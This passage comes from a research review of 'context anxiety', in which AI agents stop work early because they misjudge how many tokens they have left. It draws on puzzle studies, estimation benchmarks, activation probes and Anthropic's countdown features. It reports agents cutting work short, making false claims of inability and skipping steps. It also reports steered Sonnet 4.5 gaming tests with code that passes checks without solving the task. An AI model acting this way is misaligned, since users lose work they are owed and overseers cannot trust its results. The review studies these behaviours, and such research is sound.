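Among the 1,007 correct answers, those with worried remarks were 2,323 tokens longer by the same method. The paper converts this to 54% by dividing by the regression's intercept, which must have been about 4,300 tokens. The intercept in this type of regression can depend on which model and disk count serve as the baseline, so the token figure is more reliable than the percentage.

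The extra tokens are probably in the reasoning rather than the list of moves, because the shortest solution to a given puzzle has a fixed number of moves. Some may come from deliberation about whether to write everything out, in which case the worry about length would itself use up tokens. Others may just reflect more difficulty solving the puzzle.

Among the wrong answers too, runs with worried remarks used more tokens than runs without them. If the models had mostly quit early to save space, we would expect those runs to have used fewer. The comparison doesn't adjust for difficulty, and long reasoning on the hardest puzzles may be hiding many short refusals. Still, runs described as "anxiety-driven" in this study can't simply be treated as runs that stopped early.

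### An estimate made after the fact

*Lost in Context* traces the behaviour to poor estimates of how many tokens a task needs. The MIT team asked each model for a token estimate and divided it by the actual number. They capped the highest and lowest 1% of ratios at the cut-off values so that a few wild guesses would not dominate. On average, the estimates were about 24% too high in runs with worried remarks and about 19% too low in the other runs.

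The team asked for the estimate after the model had answered, so it is weaker confirmation than it appears. The prompt contained the finished solution and told the model to count the tokens in it, excluding the reasoning. The estimate is therefore a count of existing text. To explain why a model stopped, we would need its forecast of the text still to come, which is the $\hat{N}$ defined earlier.

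A high count might be a result of stopping early. Suppose a model lists the first 200 moves of a ten-disk solution and adds that the pattern continues. If it is then asked how many tokens the solution takes, it might give a figure for the whole list, and the ratio would be far above 1. Nobody has shown that this happened, but asking for the estimate before the answer would have ruled out this possibility.

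An average error in $\hat{N}$ is also too small to have made these models stop, unless they badly misjudged $R$, the room remaining, as well. If Sonnet 3.7 did forecast the length of a ten-disk answer and got it 24% too high, it would have expected about 31,700 tokens instead of 25,575, which is still less than half of its limit. For R1 the figure would be about 16,500 out of 60,000. Some individual forecasts may have been much worse than average. But a model that has picked up an output limit of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens from older text would refuse the ten-disk puzzle even with a perfect forecast. The study did not ask the models what they took their limit to be.

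### The grid puzzles

Igbinedion and colleagues repeated the test with a different puzzle to see whether the result was specific to the Tower of Hanoi. The model had to find the shortest path across a square grid with blocked cells. The grids ran from 5×5 to 12×12, with 30 puzzles at each size. Accuracy was again much lower in runs with worried remarks, but for this test the paper reports only the raw gap, without adjusting for model or grid size.

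The paper estimates that an $n \times n$ grid takes $4n^3$ output tokens, or about 6,900 for the largest. This assumes that the model prints the entire grid after each of its $2n$ moves. But the prompt asks only for lines such as "Move UP", and 24 of those take perhaps 100 tokens. The answers were therefore far too short to come near any limit, and a model that called one too long was badly wrong. Some models may have redrawn the grid in their reasoning and expected that to take too many tokens, or the judges, whose instructions were written for another puzzle, may have flagged something else.

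Correct answers with worried remarks were longer on the Tower of Hanoi but shorter on the grids, although the paper states that the grid results mirror the Tower of Hanoi results in direction and size. Only the Tower of Hanoi results support the finding that worry makes successful answers longer, and the grid results are evidence against it.

### Why Sonnet 4.5 scores low

Sonnet 4.5, the model that made context anxiety famous, has the second-lowest share in the study, and Sonnet 3.7 has the highest. Cognition, by contrast, reported that it saw the behaviour in Sonnet 4.5 and had never noticed it in earlier generations.

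The two reports probably concern different limits. Cognition's agent worked through long sessions in which the context window gradually filled. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the same circumstances. Anthropic found that compaction didn't fix the trouble and had to add context resets. In the puzzle experiment, each run began with a short prompt and ended after one answer. Even a ten-disk solution fills only about an eighth of a 200,000-token window. If Anthropic's service gave Sonnet 4.5 its usual count of token usage in these runs, the count would have shown nearly all of the window free.

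The judges also counted only remarks about the length of the final answer, which is narrower than what Cognition saw. They would have missed an agent that took a shortcut or wrote itself a summary without explaining why.

Sonnet 4.5's low share of anxiety-driven failures is not entirely to its credit either. It failed about 29 puzzles with twelve disks, but had only about eight anxiety-driven failures in the whole experiment. So in at least 21 runs, the answer could not fit by the paper's figures, yet the judges found no warning in the model's reasoning. The paper counts these runs as capability-driven, though some may have been truncations, which fit neither of its two classes.

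The Claude results suggest that cutting work short because an answer is getting long and cutting it short because the context window is filling up are separate habits. That would explain why scores on one-shot puzzles are a poor guide to how an agent will behave six hours into a job.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

People had already argued publicly about whether models fail at the Tower of Hanoi or merely stop. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle, making each steadily harder. They worked mainly with Sonnet 3.7 and R1, and allowed up to 64,000 tokens. Accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain difficulty, which for the Tower of Hanoi was around eight disks or slightly more.

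The models reasoned more as the puzzles got harder, but near the point of collapse they began to reason less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a basic limit on how far such models can scale up their reasoning. When they put the full solution algorithm in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same point.

Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment largely drafted by Anthropic's Claude Opus. The comment blamed output limits, citing as evidence a replication posted on Twitter in which a model had written, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here."

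The argument changed between versions of the comment. The original estimate was based on a model having to write out the full list of moves again at each step of its reasoning, which was one way to read Apple's prompt. At 10 tokens per move, $2^N$ moves would then take about $5(2^N)^2$ tokens, and 64,000 tokens would run out at six or seven disks, close to the observed collapse. Commenters pointed out that the models write the list only once, which takes about $10(2^N - 1)$ tokens, so 64,000 tokens are enough for twelve disks.

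The collapse before nine disks therefore came long before any real limit. Lawsen concluded that models may be "poorly calibrated about their own context length capabilities" and stop too soon. Lawsen had first argued that the models were really running out of room, but ended up describing false urgency, three months before Cognition named the behaviour.

For the main experiment, Lawsen asked several models to write a short program that solves the puzzle with fifteen disks, and they nearly always succeeded in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen concedes that there were too few trials for firm statistics. The result shows that the models knew the method, but not knowing it doesn't explain Apple's results, since the models Apple tested failed even when given the method. They couldn't carry it out for hundreds of steps, and writing a program doesn't require that.

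Shojaee and colleagues answered in a revised version of their paper. Their best argument is that the first wrong move comes early, typically within the first 100 of 1,023 moves with ten disks and around move 40 or 50 of 255 with eight. A model that stops to save space leaves a list that is correct up to where it ends, so a list with a wrong move at step 40 has failed for another reason. Even rare errors can ruin a long answer. With one error per hundred moves, a ten-disk solution would be correct about three times in 100,000.

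This reply is incomplete, though, because the Apple team kept only responses that followed the requested format, which included a sequence of moves. That filter might have excluded responses in which the model declined to list the moves, leaving mostly wrong moves among the failures. And if the simulator recorded a list that stopped at move 100 as a failure at move 100, some of the early failures would be early stops rather than wrong moves.

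*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports a changed set-up in which Sonnet 3.7, R1 and another DeepSeek model attempted the Tower of Hanoi with a budget of 30,000 tokens. No answer was truncated, and the paper concludes that token limits were not the main constraint. This shows that the models did not run out of tokens, but it does not rule out false urgency, because a model that wrongly predicts it will run out will also stop before the limit.

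Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) used a better test in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and started each new request from the position it had reached. Each reply was short, so the model had little reason to rush or stop early, but it still began to fail at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns and shared a record of the moves, they struggled with four or more disks, often moving disks back and forth endlessly.

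Gemini used fewer tokens per request once the puzzle got beyond what it could solve, even though each request was for only a few moves. A model can therefore reduce its reasoning on a hard problem even when the answer is short, so the drop in reasoning that Apple noticed doesn't prove that the models were trying to save tokens.

Part of the dispute was about a different puzzle, River Crossing. Lawsen was right that some of Apple's larger examples had no solution. Apple's team later dropped those examples and kept its conclusion.

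On the Tower of Hanoi, each side may have been right about different models. Apple relied mostly on Sonnet 3.7 and R1. *Lost in Context* later found that these were the two models that mentioned length in most of their failures. Lawsen's explanation is plausible for many of those failures, including many on puzzles that fitted easily within the token budget. Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never mentioned length and solved fewer puzzles than any other model in that study, and the larger Gemini model failed even in short steps. The puzzle itself seems to have been too hard for at least the Gemini models.

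## Whether models can estimate length, and what their activations show

The models in *Lost in Context* estimated the length of answers they had already written. An agent deciding whether to continue has the harder task of tracking how many tokens it has used and predicting how many more the job will take. Several groups have tested models on these two skills, partly because customers want to know what an agent will cost. The models do badly at both, but their most common error would lead them to overrun a budget rather than stop early.

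### Writing to a requested length

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LIFEBench*, asked 26 models for texts of ten set lengths, from 16 to 8,192 words. The tasks included answering questions, summarising and creative writing. They measured each text by its relative deviation,

$$LD = \frac{L_{\text{output}} - L_{\text{constraint}}}{L_{\text{constraint}}},$$

so a text half as long as requested has a deviation of −0.5. When the prompt asked for an exact length, the average deviation, ignoring its sign, was 13% for OpenAI's o3-mini, 28% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 30% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 36% for DeepSeek R1.

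Results were much worse for long texts. Zhang and colleagues also asked each model to end its text with a word count. In the examples they show, models wrote too much on short requests and too little on long ones, and the count they reported was closer to the requested length than the true count was. One small model, GLM-4-9B-Chat, repeated the number in the prompt, so it was probably not counting.

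The error on long texts could cause false urgency, because a model that has written 3,000 words but estimates 6,000 will underestimate how much room it has left. Cognition described the same underestimate in Sonnet 4.5. But the inflated counts in this test seem to come from the requested length, and an agent fixing a list of bugs has no requested length to copy.

Some models also stopped early or refused, much more often for requests above 4,096 words. At 8,192 words, roughly 11,000 tokens, this happened in more than a tenth of responses on average. Some models falsely claimed they could not do what the prompt asked. In a harder test, Zhang and colleagues asked for at least 32,768 words, or about the model's output limit if that was lower. Only seven models, all from the Claude and Qwen families, reached the target even in the longest tenth of their outputs. Most of the others stopped far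 below their output limits.

That looks like false urgency, but a habit of writing short answers would also produce most of it. The false claims of inability are the only hint of an assumed limit, and nobody varied the limit to check.

Reasoning before answering helped a little. With reasoning switched on, Sonnet 3.7 would use its reasoning trace to draft a text, count the words and revise. This partly worked for short texts and failed for long ones. It also uses many tokens, because the model has to write out both the draft and the count.

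### Forecasting what an agent will use

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, had eight models forecast their own token use on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults with tests that check each repair. The models included Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each could inspect the code and run commands before forecasting, but was not supposed to attempt the repair. The same models did the repairs in another part of the study, which gave their actual token use.

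All eight models underestimated token use. The underestimates were largest for input tokens, where the forecasts stayed within a narrow range even as actual use rose into the millions. A worked example in the prompt could have lowered the forecasts, but the models still underestimated without it.

Sonnet 4.5 made the best forecasts of output tokens, with a correlation of 0.39 between forecast and actual use, which accounts for about 15% of the variation between tasks. The model best known for context anxiety was therefore relatively good at telling large tasks from small ones in this test, but it still underestimated how many tokens they would take.

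Nobody could forecast these figures precisely. Across four runs at the same fault, the highest token count was typically about twice the lowest, and in extreme cases it was 30 times the lowest. Human judgements of difficulty also predict token use only weakly. Of the faults that experts expected a developer to fix in less than 15 minutes, 6.7% took more tokens than the average fault rated at over an hour.

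The low forecasts for input tokens may partly reflect how providers bill, since they charge for the history again on every call. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula in which $g$ tokens added to the context add $n \times g$ input tokens over the next $n$ calls. A 2,000-token file with 40 calls left therefore adds 80,000 input tokens, and a model that counts the file only once will greatly underestimate the total, even if it has judged the work correctly. Billing can't explain everything, though, because the forecasts for output tokens were also too low.

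Ouyang and colleagues tested newer models. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4's forecasts of its total token use were too high or too low by an average of 152,000 tokens. The model also gave ranges that should have contained the true figure 90% of the time, but on tasks that the team ran repeatedly, they contained it 52.7% of the time.

The team compared these forecasts with those of a statistical model trained on records of earlier runs. Before the work began, the statistical model was hardly better, with an average error of 144,000 tokens. Once the agent was under way, the error in predicting the remaining tokens was 80,000 for the statistical model and 126,000 for GPT-5.4. So most of the error at the start seems to come from the task being unpredictable, but partway through, GPT-5.4 leaves some useful evidence unused.

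### Estimates in the middle of a task

Context anxiety shows up partway through a job, so estimates made then are the most relevant. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded complete runs by five models, then replayed each run up to each of its turns. At each turn, they told the model how much it had used and asked how much more it would need. The model could answer with a range or declare the task impossible.

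The runs covered four kinds of task: Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), questions that require several searches, software bugs from SWE-bench, and a simulated warehouse with limits on money, time and space. In the token-based tasks, Lin's team counted only newly generated tokens, which rules out the billing explanation.

For all five models and all four kinds of task, ranges that missed the true figure were more often too low than too high. Overestimates became more common later in the runs but never outnumbered underestimates. Some of the underestimates may come from runs that failed. If a model reasonably predicts that it will finish in 500 tokens, then goes off track and generates 2,000 without finishing, its prediction is recorded as too low.

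| Model | Ranges that contained the true figure, SWE-bench | Estimates that called a successful run impossible, all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 44.3% | 6.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 30.3% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 6.5% | 4.9% |

The last column is the closest these studies come to measuring false urgency, because it covers runs that the model gave up on but that went on to succeed. It probably overstates the problem in these tasks, since a model might call a Sokoban puzzle impossible because it thinks a box is stuck, regardless of how many tokens remain. Many of the runs were also short, with caps of 2,500 tokens for Sokoban and 3,500 for the search questions, so they provide little evidence about an agent that has been working for hours.

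Overconfidence was far more common. In runs that eventually failed, the models still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Lin and colleagues calculated that automatically ending a run the first time the model called the task impossible would save 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, depending on the model, and lower the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

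Training improved these judgements unevenly. After fine-tuning on example answers, a small Qwen model's accuracy at telling feasible Sokoban tasks from impossible ones rose from 25.5% to about 90%. Its ranges improved less, containing the true figure 10.5% of the time at first and 47% after further training with rewards. Training with rewards alone failed, and in some cases the model learned to call every task impossible. On a different kind of task, trained models scored only 17% to 36% of what they had scored on the task they trained on.

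### Why low forecasts don't explain early stops

A model stops for lack of room when it expects to need more tokens than it thinks it has ($\hat{N} > \hat{R}$). The agent studies show that $\hat{N}$ is usually too low, which makes a model more likely to carry on. Shao and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.6 also tended to undercount the tokens in its context, which makes $\hat{R}$ too high and has the same effect. If these were the only errors, agents would mostly run out of room in the middle of a job.

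When an agent stops early because of an estimate, the most likely error is in the limit it assumes. Suppose a job needs another 50,000 tokens, the agent forecasts 30,000, and its window has 700,000 left. If the agent has used 190,000 tokens and assumes its window is 200,000, it will still stop, because it thinks it has only 10,000 left. Cognition's workaround fits this explanation, since the shortcuts disappeared when the model had a larger window, even though the work was the same.

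A model that guesses low on average could still guess very high once in a hundred sessions, which might be enough to produce the field reports. All of these studies also prompted models for an estimate, but a model in the middle of a repair may never make one.

### Length and progress in the activations

A model's stated estimate may not reflect everything it has computed. Activations are the numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes text. A probe is a simple predictor, such as a classifier, that researchers train on those numbers to recover some property of the text, without changing the model. If the probe works on new examples, the activations contain information about that property.

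Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, tested whether probes could predict the length of an answer before the model had written any of it. They recorded the activations at the end of each prompt, let the model answer, and counted the tokens. They then trained a small neural network as the probe to predict the token count from the activations, using 60% of the data for training and keeping 20% for the final test. The main experiments used four chat models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, each with seven or eight billion parameters, and the versions of those models without chat training.

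For the chat models, the predicted lengths followed the actual lengths closely. The signal was strongest in the middle layers. The predictions were less accurate when the team trained the probe on one collection of prompts and tested it on another, but they still correlated strongly with the actual lengths.

The team then asked the models to estimate the length of their answers in tokens. The untrained versions did no better than chance at ranking their answers by length, and most of the chat models did only slightly better. The team scored the estimates by Spearman correlation, which compares only their order with that of the true lengths, so a model that always guessed half the true length would still get a perfect score.

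The comparison gives the probe an advantage, because it was trained on many examples labelled with their true lengths, while the models got no feedback. The result is also old, and what held for the small models of that time may not hold for current ones. The probe may not have found a plan, since it could do quite well by recognising the kind of request. A request for an essay, for example, leads to a longer answer than a question about a date.

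Other researchers have looked for signs of how far along a model is. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that a linear probe, the simplest kind, can predict from the current token's activations how far a model has got through its reasoning. To turn progress into a token estimate, the model would also need a good count of what it has written. If it has written $t$ tokens and is a fraction $p$ of the way through, the number remaining is

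$$N = t \, \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

If a model has written 2,000 tokens, a progress reading of 10% means that 18,000 remain, and a reading of 5% means that 38,000 remain. Small errors in early readings therefore cause large errors in the estimate of remaining length. The final length is also not fully determined this early, because a model that continues several times from the same point will finish at different lengths.

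For whole agent tasks, activations seem to add little to the model's own forecast. Ouyang and colleagues adapted two methods that predict the length of a single response from a model's activations, and applied them to Qwen3.8-27B. At the start of a SWE-bench task, the two methods were off by an average of 232,000 and 209,000 tokens, and the model's stated forecast was off by 221,000. This makes sense if the length of a task depends mostly on test results and files that the agent has not seen yet.

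A poor stated estimate therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks the information, at least for a single answer. A developer with access to the activations might get a better figure from a probe than from asking the model, and could put that figure in the prompt. But Dong and colleagues leave open whether these activations influence what the model writes. Even an accurate prediction of length in the activations could have no effect on when the model stops.

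Probes of this kind also predict how much the model will write, which may be less than the task needs. If a model is about to list ten moves of a disk puzzle and add that the pattern continues, an accurate probe should predict a short answer. Probes could therefore help show when a model becomes likely to stop early. On a ten-disk puzzle, a short prediction before the first word would suggest that the model was never going to list all the moves. If the prediction instead started long and dropped sharply partway through, that would suggest that something in the reasoning changed the model's course.

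None of these probes measured the limit a model assumes, which is the quantity most likely to be wrong. Researchers could run the same task under two window sizes, as Cognition did, and train a probe to predict which one the model had.

### Desperation and the token budget

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic looked for signs of pressure in the activations of Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that emotion. The team averaged the activations over each set of stories, subtracted the average across all emotions, and removed patterns common in emotionally neutral text. The result for each emotion was a vector, or direction in the model's activations, and the team could measure how strongly any text activated it.

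One of their examples involves a token budget. During a Claude Code session inside Anthropic, Sonnet 4.5 wrote in its reasoning that it had reached 501,000 tokens and needed to be efficient. At that point, the "desperate" vector became more active and the "happy" vector less active.

This single excerpt can't show how often this happens, especially since the team generally picked such examples from the transcripts in which a vector was most active. The urgency may also have been justified. The token count is well above Sonnet 4.5's standard window of 200,000, so the session must have had a larger window or counted tokens across several windows. With a million-token window, about half would have been left. The model then said it would continue with the remaining tasks, so the excerpt doesn't show it stopping early.

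The vector may also respond to scarcity in general. The team found that the words it makes more likely include "urgent" and "bankrupt" as well as "desperate". A remark about a dwindling budget is close in meaning to the first two.

The team also tested whether the vectors affect behaviour by steering the model, which means adding a multiple of a vector to its activations while it works. The relevant test used seven programming tasks with requirements that no honest solution could meet. The model could admit this or cheat, for example by writing code that passed the tests without doing what the task asked.

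Sonnet 4.5 cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers turned the "desperate" vector down as far as they tried, and about 70% when they turned it up by the same amount. The "calm" vector had the opposite effect. The model cheated about 65% of the time when they suppressed it and about 10% when they strengthened it. In one task, the model had to add up a list of numbers faster than Python allows. It cheated in 30% of runs without steering and in 100% with a moderate push towards desperation. In one of those steered runs, it checked whether the first ten numbers were evenly spaced and, if so, used a formula that would give wrong totals for many other lists.

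The steered model did this without any sign of desperation in its text. If the same is true of token budgets, a model under pressure could cut corners without mentioning that it is short of room.

Sofroniew and colleagues did not steer the model in the token-budget session, so the link between a low budget, the "desperate" vector and shortcuts is still a guess. Cheating on a test also differs from abandoning a job. In the programming tasks, the desperate model did more to make its work look finished, whereas an agent with context anxiety often leaves work openly undone. To connect the vector to early stopping, researchers would have to change only the stated budget, check whether the vector's activation changes, and test whether suppressing it reduces early stops.

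The desperation vector measures how relevant the concept of desperation is to the text at that point, and in these experiments its activation was enough to change what the model did. The team says this does not show that the model feels desperate. The vectors come from stories about fictional characters, and they also respond to emotions in what a user writes. The team found no lasting emotional state that belonged to Claude in particular.

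## What happens when a model is shown a countdown

Field reports suggest that a countdown does not reliably prevent false urgency. Sonnet 4.5 came with a countdown, and a countdown was the most common trigger in Fable 5. This is unexpected if models stop early because they guess their limit wrong, since a model with a countdown can read $R$ instead of estimating it.

### The count that Anthropic's service adds

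Anthropic calls its countdown for the context window "context awareness". According to Anthropic, its service automatically adds two kinds of message. The first goes into the system prompt of every request and gives the size of the window as a plain number, such as 200000. The second follows each tool call and reads, for example, "Token usage: 35000/200000; 165000 remaining". Images count toward token usage.

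The service wraps the second message in a tag labelled as a system warning, even in this example, where more than four fifths of the window is free. A model might react to the word "warning" as well as to the number. An experimenter could test this by sending the same figures under a neutral label.

The count of remaining tokens updates only after a tool call. Suppose the model reads that 165,000 tokens remain and then writes 12,000 tokens of analysis before it calls another tool. It now has 153,000 left, but it has to work that out from its own poor estimate of how much it has written. In a conversation without tools, it gets the total and no updates.

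The stated total used to depend on the customer. In October 2025, Anthropic set it to 200,000 tokens by default, 500,000 for enterprise users of its chat service and one million for organisations in the long-context beta. Cognition's workaround therefore probably changed the total written into Sonnet 4.5's input, which would explain how the model could respond to a larger window without ever filling it.

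At that time, Anthropic also wrote that it had trained Claude to use the count to persist with a task until the very end. Cognition had described nearly the opposite a month earlier. The 2026 versions of the documentation no longer mention this training and give the count a more modest purpose, to let the model manage long tasks within the remaining space.

It is harder to establish which models still receive the count. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic listed four: Sonnet 5, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. By 25 November, that list included only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, although Anthropic's general prompting guide had still named all four on 21 November. Anthropic was already phasing out Sonnet 4.5 on its own platforms. It may have stopped sending the messages to Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 4.6, or it may have corrected an error in its list. Comparisons between old and new sessions of those two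 models need to allow for both possibilities.

Anthropic's newest models, including Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.2, don't receive the count. Anthropic hasn't said why. One possible reason is that the count made models stop early, which would fit the advice for Fable 5. But a count of the window is also less useful when the window holds a million tokens and the service can compact it.

### Countdowns that a harness adds

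Developers can write their own countdown into the input of any model. *context-awareness*, by hesreallyhim, describes a plugin that does this for Claude Code. According to hesreallyhim, Claude Code shows the user how full the context is but doesn't show the model. Partway through a session, the plugin inserts a line with four figures: the context is 32% full, the last turn added 3.2 percentage points, a tool call uses about 0.38% on average, and about 179 tool calls remain.

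The last of these figures, 179 calls, is the free 68% divided by 0.38%. Anthropic's messages give only $R$, in tokens, so the model has to estimate $N$, the number of tokens the job still needs. The plugin gives the remaining room in tool calls and also lists how many calls typical tasks take, such as 5 to 15 for a small feature. A model with 179 calls left can tell that a small feature will fit without forecasting tokens.

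According to the plugin's documentation, this estimate can be badly wrong. It uses the session's average, so one large file can skew it, and it is unreliable for a few calls after a compaction. In a response quoted in the documentation, Claude named this figure as the one that guides its decisions. Models' reports about their own workings are weak evidence, and no measurements support this one.

The plugin also gives the model instructions that depend on the percentage. From 70% the model should be brief. From 80% it should suggest a fresh session for substantial new work, on the grounds that its judgement is probably getting worse. From 90% it should wrap up, avoid consequential decisions and warn the user before accepting more work. Anthropic lists very similar behaviour in Fable 5 as a fault, but a model using this plugin would be following its instructions.

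Percentages suit small windows better than large ones. In a hypothetical usable window of 800,000 tokens, the 80% mark leaves 160,000, enough to write the five test files from the earlier example sixteen times. Under the 90% instruction, compaction is also a reason to wrap up, although in Claude Code the agent can keep working afterwards.

Two other features could mislead someone studying such an agent. The plugin reports after every tenth tool call while the window is less than a quarter full, but after every call once it is more than 70% full. A model that behaves differently late in a session may be reacting to the more frequent reminders. Another option, off by default, lowers the model's reasoning effort to medium when the window is half full and to low at 70%. The agent would then think less late in the session because of this setting, but to an observer it could look just like rushing.

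### Task budgets

Anthropic's newer countdown tracks the tokens left for a task instead of the space left in the context window. Anthropic's *Task budgets* explains that the developer sets a total for everything the model does in response to one user message, however many requests that takes. Thinking, tool calls, tool results and replies all count. The service inserts the remaining amount throughout the run, updating it while the model is writing as well as after tool calls. Anthropic intends the model to pace itself and finish with something usable, such as a summary of its findings, instead of stopping mid-action.

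The feature has been in beta since 2026. By late November it worked with Opus 4.7 and every later Opus model, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and the Fable and Mythos models. It did not work with Haiku 4.5, so no current model in the documentation receives both of Anthropic's countdowns. It was also unavailable in Claude Code and Cowork, so if an agent in either product hurries because of a countdown, that countdown came from another source.

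A task budget is advisory, so the model may exceed it, for example when stopping in the middle of an action would do more harm than finishing. The enforced limit is max_tokens, which applies separately to each request. In Anthropic's sample code, the task budget is 64,000 tokens and max_tokens is 128,000, so software would not stop the model when its budget reached zero.

An advisory budget complicates the definition of false urgency, because nothing forces the agent to stop when the budget runs out. Suppose an agent has 2,000 tokens left in its task budget and 900,000 free in its context window. If it wraps up, it is doing what the developer asked. For such a budget, $R$ has to be what remains of the allowance the developer intended. The agent's urgency is false if it stops with enough of that allowance left for the remaining work, either because it misjudged the work or because it received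 the wrong number.

Anthropic intends a model under a task budget to hurry somewhat near the end. Thinking counts toward the budget, so the model thinks less as the budget shrinks. This is sensible if the remaining work is routine, but if the hardest step comes last, the model will give it the least thought. Cognition saw Sonnet 4.5 settle on fixes sooner as its context window filled, and a model under a task budget might do the same by design.

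Anthropic advises developers to avoid showing Fable 5 explicit context-budget counts, yet it offers task budgets for the same model. The two positions are compatible because a context count measures the space left in the window, while a task budget sets how many tokens the developer wants the model to use. But the model sees both as a shrinking number of tokens, and Anthropic doesn't say whether task budgets also make Fable 5 more likely to suggest a new session.

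### How spent tokens can count twice

Anthropic illustrates the accounting with an agent that checks a code repository for security problems on a budget of 100,000 tokens. In its first request, the agent uses 5,000 tokens to think and call a tool, leaving 95,000. The tool returns 2,800 tokens of output, and the agent uses 4,000 more to think and make a second call, leaving 88,200. The second call returns 1,200 tokens, and the agent writes a final report of 6,000, which brings the total used to 19,000 and leaves 81,000.

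The client (the developer's program) resends the whole history with each request, about 20,820 tokens of input in all. The service counts each token against the budget only once, when the model first produces or receives it.

A request can also include an optional value called "remaining", which sets where the countdown starts. Developers need it when their own program has compacted the conversation, because the service can't count tokens that have been removed. If a client lowers this value after every request while also sending the full history, the service subtracts tokens that the client has already subtracted.

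In June 2026, an earlier version of Anthropic's *Task budgets* warned that this makes the countdown fall too fast and causes Claude to wrap up sooner than the budget requires. Anthropic gave no figures for the error, but its own example makes it easy to work out. Before the third request, the client has recorded 11,800 tokens as spent, so it sets "remaining" to 88,200. The service finds the same 11,800 tokens in the history and subtracts them again, then subtracts the 7,200 that are new:

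$$88{,}200 - 11{,}800 - 7{,}200 = 69{,}200.$$

| Request | New tokens | Value the client sends | Correct remainder | Remainder shown to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | none | 95,000 | 95,000 |
| 2 | 6,800 | 95,000 | 88,200 | 83,200 |
| 3 | 7,200 | 88,200 | 81,000 | 69,200 |

A gap of 11,800 tokens would hardly matter with so much left, but it grows as the run goes on. If the total is $B$ and the agent has spent $S$ before the current request, the correct starting figure is $B - S$, while the model starts from

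$$(B - S) - S = B - 2S.$$

The faulty countdown reaches zero when $S = B/2$, with half of the budget unspent. An agent that uses 2,000 tokens per request under the same budget of 100,000 should be able to make 50 requests. After 25, the service would show it an empty budget, although 50,000 tokens remain.

An agent that stops at that point has made no error, because it read the number correctly and acted on it. The stop is still premature by the definition above, but the client needs repair, because a better-calibrated model would stop just as early.

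The developer may have trouble finding the cause. Anthropic said in June that only the model receives the countdown, and that the service's responses contain no field for the remaining budget. The developer's records would show 50,000 unspent tokens and an agent that claimed to be out of room, which looks exactly like context anxiety. The error could explain later complaints about models that support task budgets, but not Cognition's report, which came several months before task budgets were introduced.

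A home-made countdown can be wrong in a similar way if the harness subtracts all billed tokens, because the bill includes the repeated history. In the security example, the client sends about 20,820 input tokens and the model generates 15,000. Subtracting both would leave about 64,000, even further below the correct 81,000.

### After a compaction or a new message

After a compaction, the model can make the opposite error and overestimate its remaining budget. In Anthropic's example, an agent has used 45,000 tokens of a 128,000-token budget when the client summarises the history. The client should then send a "remaining" value of 83,000. If it sends nothing, the countdown restarts from 128,000, and the agent may exceed the budget by as much as 45,000 tokens.

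The client must then send the same 83,000 with every later request, since the service counts the new tokens itself. The client should subtract only the tokens in messages that have left the history, not those in the new summary. A developer could easily get this wrong, because the value has to go down once after each compaction and stay the same the rest of the time. Changing it at every request also costs money, since it prevents the service from reusing text it has already processed. When Anthropic's own service compacts the conversation during a run, the countdown continues without any correction from the client.

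According to Anthropic, the full budget becomes available again when the user sends a message without tool results, because such a message begins a new turn. But in November 2026 the company added that, "today", the history of earlier turns still counts against that budget for as long as it stays in the context. In the security example, a follow-up question would therefore start with about 81,000 tokens left instead of 100,000.

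The effect is worst when the first turn has used up its budget. When the user types "Continue", the service grants another 100,000 tokens. If the old history is still there, it uses up the new allowance, and the countdown starts near zero, as it was when the agent stopped. The developer can set a larger total for the next request. The word "today" suggests that Anthropic plans to change this, though the company doesn't say when.

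A real shortage can also develop when the user adds work. In Anthropic's example, a message returns a tool's output and asks the agent to check one more file. Because the message contains a tool result, it continues the current turn, so the work grows but the budget stays the same. The agent may then be right to cut the job short, and the developer should have raised the budget to cover the added request.

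### Budgets that are too small

A correct countdown can also make a model stop early if the developer sets the total too low. In June 2026, Anthropic warned that a budget clearly too small for the task, such as 20,000 tokens for several hours of coding, can make Claude decline the work, reduce its scope drastically, or stop with a partial result. Anthropic told developers to raise the budget before looking for other causes if they saw unexpected refusals or early stops after setting one.

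Anthropic's documentation from late November doesn't retract this warning. It still sets the minimum at 20,000 tokens, so developers can create the situation the warning describes.

Whether a refusal of this kind is false urgency depends on how firm the developer's limit is, which the model can't tell. If the developer really can't pay for more than 20,000 tokens, then $N$ exceeds $R$, and declining at the start wastes less than giving up halfway. But a developer who picked 20,000 as a cautious default, and would gladly have paid for 200,000, ends up with no work for no good reason.

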